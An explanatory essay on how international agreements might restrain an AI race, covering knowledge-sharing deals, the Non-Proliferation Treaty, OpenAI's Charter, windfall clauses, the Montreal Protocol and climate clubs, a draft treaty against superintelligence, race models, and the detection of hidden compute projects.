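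### Trading knowledge for restraint

A leader could make losing more bearable for its rival by offering something valuable in return for not racing. In *The IAEA Solution*, Stafford and Trager (2022) propose that the leader offer knowledge. They named the idea after the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which helps countries use nuclear technology peacefully and checks that they are not building weapons with it.

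In the model, one state leads another by some number of discoveries. Each discovery is useful in itself, and one of them will produce transformative AI, though nobody knows which. The state that makes that discovery first gains a lasting advantage, and the other suffers a lasting loss. Research costs money and sometimes causes accidents that harm both states.

Under the deal, the trailing state stops its research. Whenever the leader discovers something new, it hands over one older discovery, which keeps the gap constant. If the leader fails to share or the other state resumes research, the deal ends permanently and they compete again. The leader becomes certain to win, and the other state gets a growing stock of tested technology without doing its own research. Both suffer fewer accidents because only one of them is experimenting.

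Whether they accept depends on how far apart they are. If ordinary discoveries are worth little, a state that is far enough behind will give up with or without a deal. If they are worth more, it will keep researching however far behind it is, and the gap may have to be neither too small nor too large. Stafford and Trager give this example:

| Leader's advantage | State behind | Leader | Outcome |
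|---|---|---|---|
| 1 discovery | Prefers to race | Would share | Race |
| 2 discoveries | Would hold back | Would share | Deal |
| 3 or more | Would hold back | Prefers not to share | Race |

The state behind won't accept a deal at a gap of one because it has too good a chance of winning, and the leader won't offer one at a gap of three because the other state is too weak a threat. Higher stakes can make a deal possible. When Stafford and Trager lower the penalty for losing from 4 to 1 and keep everything else the same, no gap allows a deal, because the leader has less to fear from a race. If ordinary discoveries are valuable enough, no gap allows a deal however large the penalty is.

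A state that receives a single large payment to stop racing can take the money and carry on. If the payments are regular, the leader pulls further ahead while its rival stands still, until the leader no longer needs to pay. The rival foresees this and plans to resume racing before that point, and because the leader foresees that too, the deal may never begin. Shared knowledge keeps the rival close enough to threaten a return to the race, which gives the leader a continuing reason to honour the deal. Stafford and Trager find that this matters most when ordinary discoveries come quickly and transformative AI is still far off. In other cases only money works, and payments have supported at least one real agreement, the Montreal Protocol, through its fund for poorer countries.

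Some deals can survive without full inspection. A rival may comply even if the leader can't see whether it is secretly doing research, provided that transformative AI is a long way off or accidents are likely or damaging. If the rival can't see the leader's discoveries, the leader can share a discovery at fixed intervals. But an unlucky leader may have nothing new to share, and its rival can't tell this from cheating. Public measures of progress would help. For example, OpenAI has decided to publish how its models' perplexity, a measure of how well they predict text, has changed over time.

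The deal has serious limits as a remedy for dangerous AI. The leader keeps developing AI, so its project becomes safer only if it uses the reduced pressure to take more care. The knowledge it shares also makes its rival more dangerous if the deal collapses. Stafford and Trager concede that a complete ban may be better for the most dangerous technologies. Their model has only two states, but a third state that refused the deal, or a hidden developer, could keep racing after the second state stopped.

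### The nuclear bargain

The precedent for such an offer is the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. The United States and the Soviet Union first negotiated a draft that aimed only to stop nuclear weapons from spreading. Countries without the weapons objected to being permanently divided from those that had them, and some were close enough to building a bomb that the superpowers needed their signatures. So the superpowers revised the draft from the second half of 1967. The final treaty, which the UN General Assembly approved in June 1968, obliges its members to help one another use nuclear energy peacefully.

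About 40 countries could build nuclear weapons, but only nine have. Stafford and Trager think the Non-Proliferation Treaty is partly responsible, but the historian Dane Swango argues that the United States was not committed to rewarding countries for giving up weapons, and it also shared nuclear technology with some that had not joined. Several studies have found that countries receiving civilian nuclear help were more likely to seek or acquire weapons. One of those studies also found that countries that signed the treaty were less likely to start a weapons programme, though countries with no interest in weapons may have been more willing to sign.

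The political scientist Rebecca Davis Gibbons offers some of the best evidence for the bargain. After India tested a nuclear device in 1974, most major suppliers began requiring countries to join non-proliferation agreements before receiving help with nuclear technology, which persuaded some to join. The offer was more effective once holdouts could no longer get the same technology without signing. Free AI safety tools and open models don't create this incentive to join because they are available to everyone.

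Help with reactors did not win over the most determined countries. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the treaty, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb three years later. Alliances also helped limit the spread of nuclear weapons, since a country under American protection had less need for its own bomb. A state that gave up advanced AI might want a similar guarantee of protection as well as shared knowledge.

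### OpenAI's promise to step aside

A developer that expects to lose the race could also help the leader. In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI promised to stop competing with and start assisting any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building artificial general intelligence (AGI) first. The Charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. The trigger for assisting another project would typically be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

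This would remove a competitor at the most dangerous stage of the race. In the five-team race described above, the risk would fall from 40% to 25% if one team left, before counting any help it gave. The promise could also encourage caution in advance. Stafford and Trager suggest that an altruistic developer might influence everyone by offering to help whichever racer is safest. If rivals believed the offer, the developer might never have to act on it.

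The Charter lets OpenAI decide which projects are careful enough and how likely they are to succeed. It leaves the details to "case-by-case agreements", so rivals have no fixed obligation to rely on. An agreement to stop competing might also break antitrust law. The promise doesn't apply if the leading project is reckless, so a careless holdout in the lead would get no help and face no less competition.

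The Charter was still on OpenAI's website in late June 2026, but the company had already published newer principles. Altman (2026), in *Our principles*, lists democratization, empowerment, universal prosperity, resilience and adaptability. Euronews' *OpenAI just changed its principals* (2026) pointed out that the list does not mention stepping aside. Altman expects periods when OpenAI will need to collaborate with governments and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious safety problems before going further. This allows for a joint pause but does not commit OpenAI to helping a rival win. In June, OpenAI (2026) described these five principles, not the Charter, as the guide to its work.

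The new principles also fit poorly with the old promise. Altman wants to keep power from ending up with a handful of companies, but merging the leading projects would concentrate it. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published in November, credits competition with helping to prevent such concentration. Instead of a merger, it proposes shared standards that would require every developer to show that its safeguards are adequate before crossing an agreed threshold.

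OpenAI has therefore not clearly withdrawn the promise, but it has stopped presenting it as a guide to what it will do. It is doubtful that anyone could enforce it. A nonprofit foundation controls the company and is supposed to put its mission first, under an agreement with California's attorney general. But nine of the foundation's 11 directors also sit on the company's board, according to *OpenAI Report Card*, a website critical of the company. Lévesque (2026), in *Public Good or Private Gain?*, compares the structures of OpenAI, Google and Anthropic and concludes that all three settle conflicts between mission and money in favour of money. Keeping the promise would require OpenAI to step aside for a competitor, which would be an extreme case of that conflict.

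### Promises to share a windfall

The winner could instead promise to share what it gains. The best-known version is the Windfall Clause, which researchers at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute proposed in 2020. A company that signed it would commit to giving away part of any profits large enough to be significant on the scale of the world economy. Signing early costs little, because most companies will never earn that much and nobody yet knows which ones will.

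Suppose a company had to donate 20% of its annual profits above $1 trillion (these figures are invented). If it earned $3 trillion, it would owe $400 billion, or about $50 for each of 8 billion people. That could make a large difference to the very poor, but it would hardly compensate a rival company's owners for losing the race. In the earlier example, the rival would slow down only if losing were worth at least 35% as much as winning.

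A windfall shared with everyone would reach even hidden developers, whether or not they had raced. It can therefore make losing less frightening, but it can't reduce the profit from racing. Stafford and Trager's bargain rewards only restraint, but it can't reach developers the leader doesn't know about.

The Windfall Clause binds only companies that sign it, and no frontier developer appears to have done so. OpenAI once had a related rule, a cap on its shareholders' returns, which its *Planning for AGI and beyond* presented as a way to share benefits and avoid an incentive to deploy something catastrophically dangerous. OpenAI gave up the cap when it became a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated social purpose. Its foundation kept an endowment worth about $130 billion, by OpenAI's estimate, when the company was valued at just over $500 billion (The Fletcher School's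 *Does AI serve society or shareholders*). The foundation therefore benefits if OpenAI wins, but it has no specific obligation to a competitor that held back.

Money also does little to offset the loss of power. A government that fears domination by a rival's AI would want some control over how the rival uses it, which a promise to donate profits does not provide.

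## Trade penalties on outsiders: the Montreal Protocol and climate clubs

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 phased out the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer. Its members withheld trade from countries that did not join, as the nuclear suppliers did in the 1970s. It is the best-known treaty to have drawn in reluctant states, and every member of the United Nations has ratified it. Economists have since worked out when trade penalties can hold an agreement together, mostly for climate change, and some writers on AI governance want to use such penalties against countries that fail to regulate AI.

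### The threshold, the trade bans and the fund

The chemicals were mainly chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which cooled refrigerators and propelled aerosol sprays. They damaged the ozone layer wherever people released them, so a country that kept using them would still benefit when other countries cut back.

The Protocol had a participation threshold, meaning that it would bind no one until a set number or share of parties had joined. UNEP's *Article 16*, the clause on entry into force, required at least 11 ratifications from parties that together accounted for two thirds of the world's estimated consumption of the controlled substances in 1986. The parties met both conditions in time for the Protocol to take effect on 1 January 1989, the earliest possible date.

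After that, members had to restrict trade with outsiders in stages. The table combines UNEP's text of *Article 4* as adopted in 1987 with the later, amended version.

| Trade with a country outside the Protocol | Rule for members |
|---|---|
| Buying CFCs from it | Banned from 1990 |
| Selling CFCs to it | Banned from 1993, at first only for developing countries and later for all members |
| Buying products that contain CFCs | Banned one year after a list of such products takes effect |
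| Buying products made with CFCs but not containing them | Members to decide by 1994 whether a ban is feasible |
| Selling it technology for making or using CFCs | Members to discourage this and not to subsidise it |

In 1993 the members of the Montreal Protocol decided that a ban on products made with CFCs but not containing them was not feasible. A customs officer can find CFCs in a refrigerator but cannot tell whether a factory used them to clean a circuit board.

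An outsider could escape the bans without joining if it supplied data and the members agreed that it complied fully with the limits. Under the amended text, a member that has not accepted the limits on a particular chemical counts as an outsider for that chemical, so a country can't accept only the easy limits and avoid penalties on the rest.

Poorer countries had done little to cause the damage, and the Protocol gave them more time to comply. In 1990 the members also agreed to create a fund, under Article 10, through which richer countries pay poorer countries' extra costs of switching to other chemicals. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. By joining, a reluctant country could therefore get help as well as avoid the trade penalty.

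### Penalties or cheap substitutes?

According to *Accounting for unintended consequences of resource policy*, twenty-four countries negotiated the Protocol, and developed countries had phased out CFCs by 1995 and the rest of the world by 2010. *Of Montreal and Kyoto* (Sunstein, 2007) reports 183 ratifications and a fall of more than 95% in global emissions of ozone-depleting chemicals.

Sunstein gives most of the credit to American self-interest. The United States expected health benefits large enough to justify the required cuts even if no other country made them, and American companies led the search for substitutes. *On the preconditions for large-scale collective action* adds that scientists agreed on the cause and that the public could easily understand the danger of skin cancer.

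Several statistical studies also suggest that the penalties explain little of what countries did. Sandler and Murdoch, in *The Public Economics of the Montreal Protocol on the Ozone Layer*, found that the cuts of the late 1980s were consistent with countries acting without cooperation, and that national income explained much of the variation. Beron, Murdoch and Vijverberg (2003), in *Why Cooperate?*, found little sign that a country's largest trading partners influenced its decision to ratify.

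*Estimating strategic models of international treaty formation* (Wagner, 2016) used the dates on which countries ratified the Montreal Protocol to estimate how they affected one another. *Coercive Trade Agreements for Supplying Global Public Goods* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2019) cites Wagner's work as evidence that early members caused others to join, and that the trade bans were the reason. *Strengthening International Environmental Agreements through Trade Policy* (Lundberg, Szmurlo and Abman, 2022) found that countries ratified the Protocol's amendments faster when they liberalised trade, though such countries may have differed in other ways.

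The timing reconciles some of these findings. The first import ban began in 1990, so it can't have caused the cuts of the late 1980s, except where companies anticipated it. The countries that moved first didn't need a penalty, but the bans and the fund more plausibly explain why other countries followed, since those countries had less to gain from protecting the ozone layer or less money to spend on it. The bans also stopped manufacturers from moving to a country outside the Protocol and selling back to its members.

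### Why treaties without penalties stay small or do little

There is no world government to force a state to sign a treaty or keep to it. The economist Scott Barrett therefore studies self-enforcing treaties, in which no member gains by leaving and no outsider gains by joining. *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (Barrett 1994) finds that such treaties can achieve little when many countries share the resource.

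*Coordination vs. Voluntarism and Enforcement in Sustaining International Environmental Cooperation* (Ruhr University Bochum, 2021) summarises a later version of the theory, in which countries first decide whether to join an agreement. The members then decide together whether to act, and finally each outsider decides for itself. Suppose 100 countries can each cut pollution at a cost of 1, and each cut is worth 0.4 to every country. A country that acts alone pays 1 to get 0.4, so none does. Three members acting together get 1.2 each, a net gain of 0.2. If one left, the other two would stop, because each would get only 0.8 for a cost of 1, and the one that left would lose its gain of 0.2 too.

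A fourth country would rather stay out, because it gets 1.2 as an outsider but would net only 0.6 as a member (a benefit of 1.6 minus a cost of 1). The treaty therefore holds with three members and delivers 3% of what full cooperation would.

A treaty can be much larger if there is less to gain from it. If each cut is worth only 0.011 to every country, members don't benefit from acting together until there are 91 of them, and a treaty of 91 is stable. But even if all 100 countries took part, each would gain only 0.1. *A Theory of International Cooperation* (Barrett 1998) accordingly finds that the number of countries that can sustain cooperation depends on the problem, ranging from fewer than three to at least 200.

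Real climate treaties have had the same trouble. In *Climate Clubs* (2015), the Yale economist William Nordhaus tested the 1997 Kyoto Protocol in a computer model of 15 countries and regions. He started with the original group of countries that had binding targets, with no penalties for leaving. In every run the group broke up, until each country was doing only what suited it alone.

### Nordhaus's climate club

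Nordhaus proposes a club whose members agree on a minimum price for carbon emissions, such as $25 a ton, and charge a uniform tariff on everything they import from non-members. The tariff doesn't depend on how much carbon went into each product, because its purpose is to make countries join, and carbon duties on particular goods would do little to achieve that. The United States, for example, exports less than 1% of its electricity, so a carbon duty on those exports would put almost no pressure on its coal-fired power stations.

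In one example, the other high-income countries have joined a climate club with a carbon price of $25 a ton, and the United States is deciding whether to follow. Without a tariff, it gains $7.0 billion a year by staying out and benefiting from the others' emissions cuts, but loses $1.2 billion a year by joining. With a 4% tariff, it loses $8.6 billion a year by staying out and gains $35.5 billion by joining, partly because it can then charge non-members the tariff.

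Nordhaus tried four carbon prices with eleven tariffs, from zero to 10%.

| Carbon price per ton | Tariff on outsiders | Members, out of 15 |
|---|---|---|
| Any | 0% | 0 |
| $25 | 1% | 9 |
| $25 | 3% or more | 15 |
| $50 | 2% | About 3, with countries continually joining and leaving |
| $50 | 6% | 13 |
| $100 | 9% | About 4, with countries continually joining and leaving |
| $100 | 10% | Fewer than 15 |

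Across all the combinations with a tariff, regions joined 68% of the time on average. Canada joined most often, at 88%, and South Africa least, at 45%, because its economy depends heavily on carbon.

The club works well only when membership requires little. In Nordhaus's basic model, the cost of cutting emissions rises with the square of the cut, so quadrupling the carbon price multiplies that cost by 16, while the harm from a given tariff stays the same. By this logic, trade penalties could get countries to accept inexpensive AI rules, such as incident reporting, much more easily than a long halt to training.

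These results depend on Nordhaus's unusual assumption that countries first amend trade law to permit the tariffs and forbid retaliation. Without retaliation, small tariffs benefit the countries that charge them. With a 2% tariff, the United States would gain $23 billion a year even as the club's only member. Barrett and Dannenberg object that a promise not to retaliate isn't credible, because countries refrain from imposing tariffs mainly for fear of retaliation. Nordhaus presents the club as an extended example, not a treaty proposal, and warns that it could endanger an open trading system that took decades to build.

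### The tipping point

If the first members gain nothing from their own tariffs, a penalty can be strong enough to keep a treaty together but too weak to get it started. Suppose there are 20 countries. Joining costs a country 4, and staying out costs it 1 for each member, because every member restricts trade with it.

| Countries that have already joined | Cost of staying out | Cost of joining | Better choice for the next country |
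|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 4 | Stay out |
| 3 | 3 | 4 | Stay out |
| 4 | 4 | 4 | Either |
| 5 | 5 | 4 | Join |
| 19 | 19 | 4 | Join |

Nobody joins first, and a group of three would break up because each member could cut its cost from 4 to 2 by leaving. But once five have joined, everyone else gains by joining. As in a stag hunt, there are two equilibria, one in which nobody joins and one in which everybody does.

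A participation threshold can move countries from nobody joining to everyone joining. Suppose the agreement binds nobody until six countries have signed. The first country can then sign without cost or risk. When the sixth signs, each member has five partners, so staying costs it 4 and leaving would cost it 5. The remaining 14 countries then have the same reason to join. With a threshold of three, the agreement would take effect while leaving still cost less than staying, so members would leave.

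The example leaves out the benefit of the agreement itself. A country that values the agreement at less than 4 may still join to avoid the penalty, but it would have been better off if the agreement had never taken effect. Sensible rules are therefore more important when a club can coerce outsiders.

Barrett and Dannenberg tested thresholds with students in Germany, who played in groups of five for small sums of money. Each player could contribute to a common good or free-ride, and a group could vote to make the benefits of trade depend on contributing. Under one rule, a single vote was enough to impose this condition. Under the other, it took effect only if three or four of the five voted for it, and those who did then had to contribute.

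| Gains from trade | Votes needed | Groups that tried the link, out of 20 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 1 | 19 | 15 coordinated well and 4 failed |
| High | 3 | 19 | Almost all coordinated well |
| Low | 1 | 20 | Fewer than half coordinated well |
| Low | 4 | 15 | All coordinated well |

When the link needed more votes, groups were slower to try it, but it was more likely to succeed. Part of that success was built into the experiment by the rule that bound supporters. All the players also had the same payoffs, so none of them represented a country that doubts the danger or expects to win a race.

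A threshold can also give a large holdout a veto. The Montreal rule counted shares of consumption as well as countries, so the first members had enough of the market for the trade bans to hurt outsiders. An AI agreement might similarly require members to hold two thirds of the world's AI compute. Any country with more than a third could then stop the agreement from taking effect by refusing to join.

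### What an AI club could withhold

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes something close to Article 4 for AI. An international body would certify countries that regulate AI to a common standard. Certified countries would refuse imports whose supply chains involve AI from uncertified countries, and could also stop selling those countries specialised chips. *Chips for Peace* (O'Keefe, 2024) proposes that the United States and its allies regulate frontier AI, share its benefits with countries that accept the rules, and prevent outsiders from undermining the rules.

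Certifying countries rather than companies gives a government a reason to look for hidden developers on its own territory, because it could lose its supply of chips over one reckless laboratory. That wouldn't help if the government itself ran the hidden project.

| Benefit withheld | What the outsider loses | What weakens the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | The means to train and run large models | Stockpiles, smuggling and domestic production |
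| Cloud services | Compute it rents abroad, which a provider can cut off at once | Customers who rent through a company in a member country |
| Markets | Sales to members | Developers that want AI for their own use or for a military |
| Models | The best AI systems for its businesses and scientists | Open models that anyone can download |

An import ban would be hardest to enforce against products that were made using AI but don't contain it. The Montreal members gave up on the equivalent rule for CFCs, and AI leaves even less trace in a finished product. Chips are more like CFCs because they are physical goods that cross borders. Members of the Protocol now trade ozone-depleting chemicals only under import and export licences, according to the WTO's *Vienna Convention and Montreal Protocol on protecting the ozone layer*. The United States already requires licences to export some advanced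 chips.

In the prisoner's dilemma described earlier, a side gets 12 if it races past a careful rival and 10 if both are careful. If the careful rival withholds trade worth 3, the side that races gets only 9. The game then becomes a stag hunt, which a participation threshold can help to solve.

### A prize larger than any trade loss

The penalty has to be larger than the gain from staying out. For CFCs, that gain was avoiding the cost of switching to substitutes, and that cost was falling. For AI, it could be the chance of a decisive lead over every other country.

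Nordhaus estimates that a 1% American tariff on Chinese goods would lower China's national income by 0.018%. If a government values winning the AI race at two years of national income and believes that staying outside the club raises its chance of winning by one percentage point, it expects to gain 2% of a year's income by staying out. The tariff would take about 110 years to cost it that much. A whole club with higher tariffs would do far more damage, but winning could also be worth more than two years' income.

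Unlike a tariff, withholding chips reduces the outsider's chance of winning. If racing would raise that chance by only half as much without the chips, the expected gain from racing also halves, whether the prize is worth two years' income or fifty. Denying chips is a much stronger penalty than a tariff against a country that cares mostly about winning. But it also costs the members money because their chipmakers lose a customer, whereas a small tariff can benefit the country that charges it.

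A seller may therefore be tempted to sell to outsiders anyway. Eichner and Pethig (2015) find in a climate model that a threat to embargo outsiders can be unnecessary, ineffective or even counterproductive, and that members sometimes have no incentive to carry it out. In some of those cases, payments between members make the threat credible. An AI club might likewise have to compensate the countries that make chips and chipmaking equipment.

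### Homemade chips and retaliation

A holdout with its own chip industry can survive without the club's chips. China already makes AI chips, and every year without imports gives it more reason to improve them. In the tipping example, suppose an outsider learns to replace half of what it used to buy, so it loses only 0.5 per member by staying out. The next country would then gain by joining only after nine others had joined. An agreement that took effect with six members would fall apart, since each would lose 4 by staying and only 2.5 by leaving. By contrast, substitutes for CFCs made joining the Montreal Protocol cheaper over time.

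Retaliation also raises the tipping point. If every outsider imposes a cost of 1 on every member in return, and five of the other 19 countries have joined, staying out costs a country 5, but joining costs it 4 plus 14 in retaliation. Joining becomes worthwhile only after 12 others have joined. In Barrett and Dannenberg's model, retaliation always puts the tipping point above half of the other countries, and they conclude that "at best, linkage is risky".

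In practice, an outsider may also retaliate where members are most vulnerable. During its 2025 trade dispute with the United States, China restricted exports of rare earths, metals that many electronics manufacturers need. A club of most large economies could withstand such retaliation more easily than the United States and a few allies could, which is a reason to recruit widely before imposing penalties. But waiting gives the holdout more time to stockpile chips and build its own.

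A country that ignored the Protocol while using 2% of the world's CFCs would have caused roughly 2% of the damage, and everyone else's cuts would still have protected most of the ozone layer. The harm from a holdout in AI might be similarly limited if each developer's systems add their own share of the danger, as in Gan's model. If the danger comes from whoever is furthest ahead, as Fudenberg and Koh assume, a club with every country but one could still fail to prevent disaster.

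## A draft treaty against superintelligence, and projects it might miss

Some researchers want a stricter agreement than a trade club, one that would stop both members and non-members from building the most dangerous systems. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) drafted a full treaty of this kind in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). They fear that superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, would wipe out humanity if developers built it with today's methods. Their treaty would halt progress towards superintelligence, possibly for decades, while people kept using existing AI. They concede that the political will for such a treaty does not yet exist.

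### Limits on training, chips and research

The main limits apply to the number of arithmetic operations that go into training a model.

| Activity | Rule |
|---|---|
| Training a new model with more than 10^24 operations | Banned |
| Further training of a model older than the treaty, with more than 10^23 operations | Banned |
| Training with 10^22 to 10^24 operations | Needs approval, monitoring and methods from an approved list |
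| Training with fewer than 10^22 operations | Free |
| Keeping a cluster of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s | Allowed only in a declared, monitored facility |

Training DeepSeek-V3 took about three times the maximum computation allowed. The limit on clusters supports the limit on training because sixteen H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, could perform 10^22 operations in about a week but would need two years for 10^24. Members would have 120 days to find and register every larger cluster. They would also track new chips from the factory onward and close any AI chip production they could not track.

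The draft also bans or controls research that would make general-purpose AI more capable or cheaper to train, improve AI chips, or undermine the monitoring. It exempts work on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis.

Inspectors would work continuously at declared facilities, using cameras, measuring power use and rerunning declared work. If they could not tell what the chips were doing, the operator would have to switch them off. A member that suspected an undeclared site could request a challenge inspection. The host country would have to let inspectors in within 24 hours, but would face no more than 20 such inspections a year.

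### A treaty built around Washington and Beijing

None of the draft's 15 articles sets a participation threshold, but much of the text makes sense only if the United States and China both join. They would be the first members of its Executive Council, and each could veto decisions of the technical body that runs the treaty from day to day. Together they could amend the treaty without a vote by the other members. American and Chinese inspectors would both have to approve in writing any training run above 10^22 operations. Officials from the two countries would interview researchers elsewhere and place auditors in high-risk organisations, and both governments would receive everything the technical body learned.

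Scher and colleagues estimate that a Chinese company would catch up about six months into an American pause. If only the United States and China paused, the next developer would probably catch up within a couple of years.

The inspections are weakest in the United States and China, where they matter most. The Executive Council must agree unanimously to a challenge inspection, so either country could block one on its own territory. If China suspected a secret laboratory in Nevada, for example, the United States could keep inspectors out. The draft partly makes up for this by letting each country use its own satellites and spies, forbidding members to interfere with them, and offering whistleblowers asylum.

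### Staying out and leaving

Members would normally refuse to sell an outsider AI chips or the equipment to make them, and would need authorisation to sell it other advanced chips. An outsider could still rent monitored chips in a member country, though Scher and colleagues suggest that members could end these rentals too. Members could then impose sanctions, asset restrictions and visa bans, with sabotage or military action as a last resort.

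A member that wanted to leave would have to give 12 months' notice and, during that time, hand over or disable its large chip clusters and chipmaking equipment. This would prevent it from building up an industry under the treaty and then leaving with it. The clause depends on the departing state's cooperation. North Korea, for example, left the Non-Proliferation Treaty and accepted the sanctions. If the treaty needs stronger barriers to withdrawal, Scher and colleagues suggest off-switches that let the United States and China permanently disable each other's clusters.

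A country with few chips and no chip industry would lose a lot by refusing to join, and would gain only a remote chance of building superintelligence. The calculation is different for the United States, whose companies design most AI chips, and for China, which makes some of its own.

### When refusing pays

Two models of states racing for advanced AI help to work out when a major power would gain by refusing. In the model by Abraham and colleagues, at RAND, each of two countries develops artificial general intelligence carefully or races. Exactly one gets there first and receives A, while the other receives B. If only one of them races, the careful country still comes first with probability x, which is less than a half. If either races, both pay c, the expected cost of the added danger. Racing is better whatever the other country does when

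(0.5 − x) × (A − B) > c

Suppose that A is 10, B is 2 and x is 20%. These numbers are invented, and the payoffs follow from the model.

| Cost of added danger (c) | Both careful | Racing past a careful rival | Careful while the rival races | Both race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 7.4 | 2.6 | 5 |
| 4 | 6 | 4.4 | −0.4 | 2 |

If the added risk from racing has an expected loss of 1, the game is a prisoner's dilemma. If the expected loss is 4, it is a stag hunt, and the change happens at 2.4. If each country would lose 80 in a disaster, ten times the difference between coming first and second, the game changes when racing adds three percentage points to the chance of disaster. A government that thought racing added one point would race, while one that thought it added five would hold back if it trusted the other to do the same.

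In a second version of the model, general AI may or may not arrive in each round, and countries earn money from ordinary AI in the meantime. Cooperation is easier to establish in this version while general AI seems unlikely to arrive soon. In the example with a cost of 1, suppose that each country chooses one policy and keeps to it. If general AI has a 10% chance of arriving in any round, both countries can settle on careful work if it earns at least 0.16 more per round than racing past a careful rival. If the chance is 50%, careful work has to earn at least 1.4 more.

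Roussel and colleagues argue that a moratorium can serve a state's own interest. In their model, the harm from losing control of the technology can outweigh everything else. Winning safely is worth 1, losing control is worth −C to everyone, and in a winner-takes-all race, losing to a safe rival is worth 0. The table applies their formulas to two equally capable states. It keeps the earlier example's 15% risk for a winner that races but assumes less uncertainty about the technology, so a state that races while its rival pauses wins 82% of the time.

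| Cost of losing control (C) | Both pause | Racing past a pausing rival | Pausing while the rival races | Both race | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.06 | 0.28 | Race |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.20 | −0.31 | −0.18 | Whatever the rival does |
| 10 | 0.50 | −0.53 | −1.04 | −1.08 | Pause |

The best choice changes when losing control is about 1.6 times as bad as winning is good, and again at about 8.9 times. These thresholds depend heavily on the assumed 15% risk of losing control. If a government believed the risk was 5%, and racing still won 82% of the time, losing control would have to be 6.8 times as bad as winning is good before it preferred a joint pause. At 1%, it would have to be 38 times as bad. A government that takes the possibility of extinction seriously might still consider losing control that bad, but one that expects an expensive accident would not.

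The two models give different results when the danger is very large. In the RAND model, racing is always the best reply to a rival that races, because one racing country is enough to cause all the harm. In Roussel and colleagues' moratorium model, a state that pauses alone can still win, and its 18% chance of winning cuts the chance of disaster from 15% to about 12%. But Roussel and colleagues assume that the race ends when somebody wins. If the loser kept building its own system, RAND's assumption would be closer to the truth.

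Both models leave out third countries, inspections and trade penalties, and assume that the two governments agree about the danger. Abraham and colleagues also assume that general AI is certain to arrive. Most importantly for the draft treaty, the cautious choice in both models still produces a winner. If both states pause, each has a 50% chance of a safe victory, whereas under the treaty neither would get superintelligence for decades. A state that refused to join would be racing against countries that had stopped.

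A chip embargo would therefore do less than it first appears to. In the RAND example with a cost of 1, a country gains 1.4 by racing past a careful rival, and that gain would disappear if losing access to chips cut the country's chance of coming first from 80% to 62.5%. But if its rivals had stopped altogether, losing the chips would only delay the country. A major state that thought the danger was small could still gain by refusing to join the treaty, unless the members could physically stop it.

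According to Roussel and colleagues, the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, warned that a moratorium by the United States alone would "hand an enormous advantage to China". The draft treaty addresses this objection by binding both countries, but the objection would still apply if one of them signed and kept a secret project.

### What gives a large project away

Advanced AI chips come from a handful of suppliers, so sales records are a good place to start looking for a hidden developer. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, report that the research group Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. It matched just 15% of the chips to specific buildings, though it was looking only for large sites. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work would still leave about a million chips unaccounted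 for.

*Introducing Plan A*, a proposal by the forecasting group AI Futures Project for a deal between the United States and China, estimates that the two countries could track down 98.5% of existing chips. The remaining 1.5% of 20.2 million is about 300,000 chips, enough for a very large cluster if one developer held them all. The group's members had different intuitions about covert projects and remain substantially uncertain, according to *additional research for plan a*. Governments could also find undeclared sites through the records of companies that supply other specialised data centre equipment, according to *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025).

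Large clusters also use a lot of electricity. According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), 100,000 H100s draw about 130 megawatts. According to 404 Media's *researchers are hunting america for hidden datacenters*, Epoch AI estimated the power use of Meta's Prometheus data centre in Ohio at 691 megawatts by combining land-use maps, permits for gas turbines and pictures of cooling equipment. Construction can also reveal a data centre before it starts operating. In *data centers buildout speeds*, Epoch AI dates the start of a project from visible land clearing or permits, and assumes that a building starts operating about 150 days after it gets its roof.

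Satellite images seem to reliably reveal data centres above about 10 megawatts, or roughly 10,000 H100s. Koopmanschap and Barten base this on one open-source program, which recognised every data centre above that size in its sample and missed all four below it. Intelligence agencies may do better, but deliberate concealment makes detection harder at any size. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that nobody could completely rule out a hidden site with 10,000 to 100,000 H100s.

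Governments could also detect a secret project through its staff. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, few enough for governments to notice if many of them changed jobs or disappeared from public view. Employees might also report the project themselves. Suppose it has 200 employees and each has a 1% chance of reporting it in a given year. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one reports it that year is 87%. If careful selection lowers each person's chance to 0.1%, the overall chance falls to 18%. Protecting whistleblowers could therefore matter as much as satellites, especially when a government runs the project.

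None of these methods works well on a handful of researchers with a new approach and ordinary computers. Scher and colleagues acknowledge this gap, and participants at the Tokyo workshop worried most about this case.

### How long a project could stay hidden

The draft's schedule for registering clusters closely follows the time a cluster of each size would need to reach the banned amount of training.

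| Size of cluster in H100s | Time to perform 10^24 operations | Planned registration |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | Under 3 hours | Day 1 |
| 10,000 | 1.2 days | Day 1 |
| 1,000 | 12 days | Day 10 |
| 100 | 117 days | Day 100 |
| 16 | 2 years | Year 2 |

These are targets for registering chips, mostly with their owners' help, not estimates of how long a deliberately hidden project would last. The last row conflicts with the treaty's text, which gives members 120 days to register everything above 16 H100s. Scher and colleagues think governments could locate large data centres within days or weeks, but they mean sites that nobody is hiding.

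Suppose that inspectors look for a hidden project using sales records, power data, satellite images, interviews and whistleblowers. Each of these five methods has a 30% chance of finding the project in a given year, independently of the others. The chance that all five miss it for a year is 0.7^5, or about 17%, so the inspectors have an 83% chance of finding it within a year. Their chance is 59% within six months and 97% within two years.

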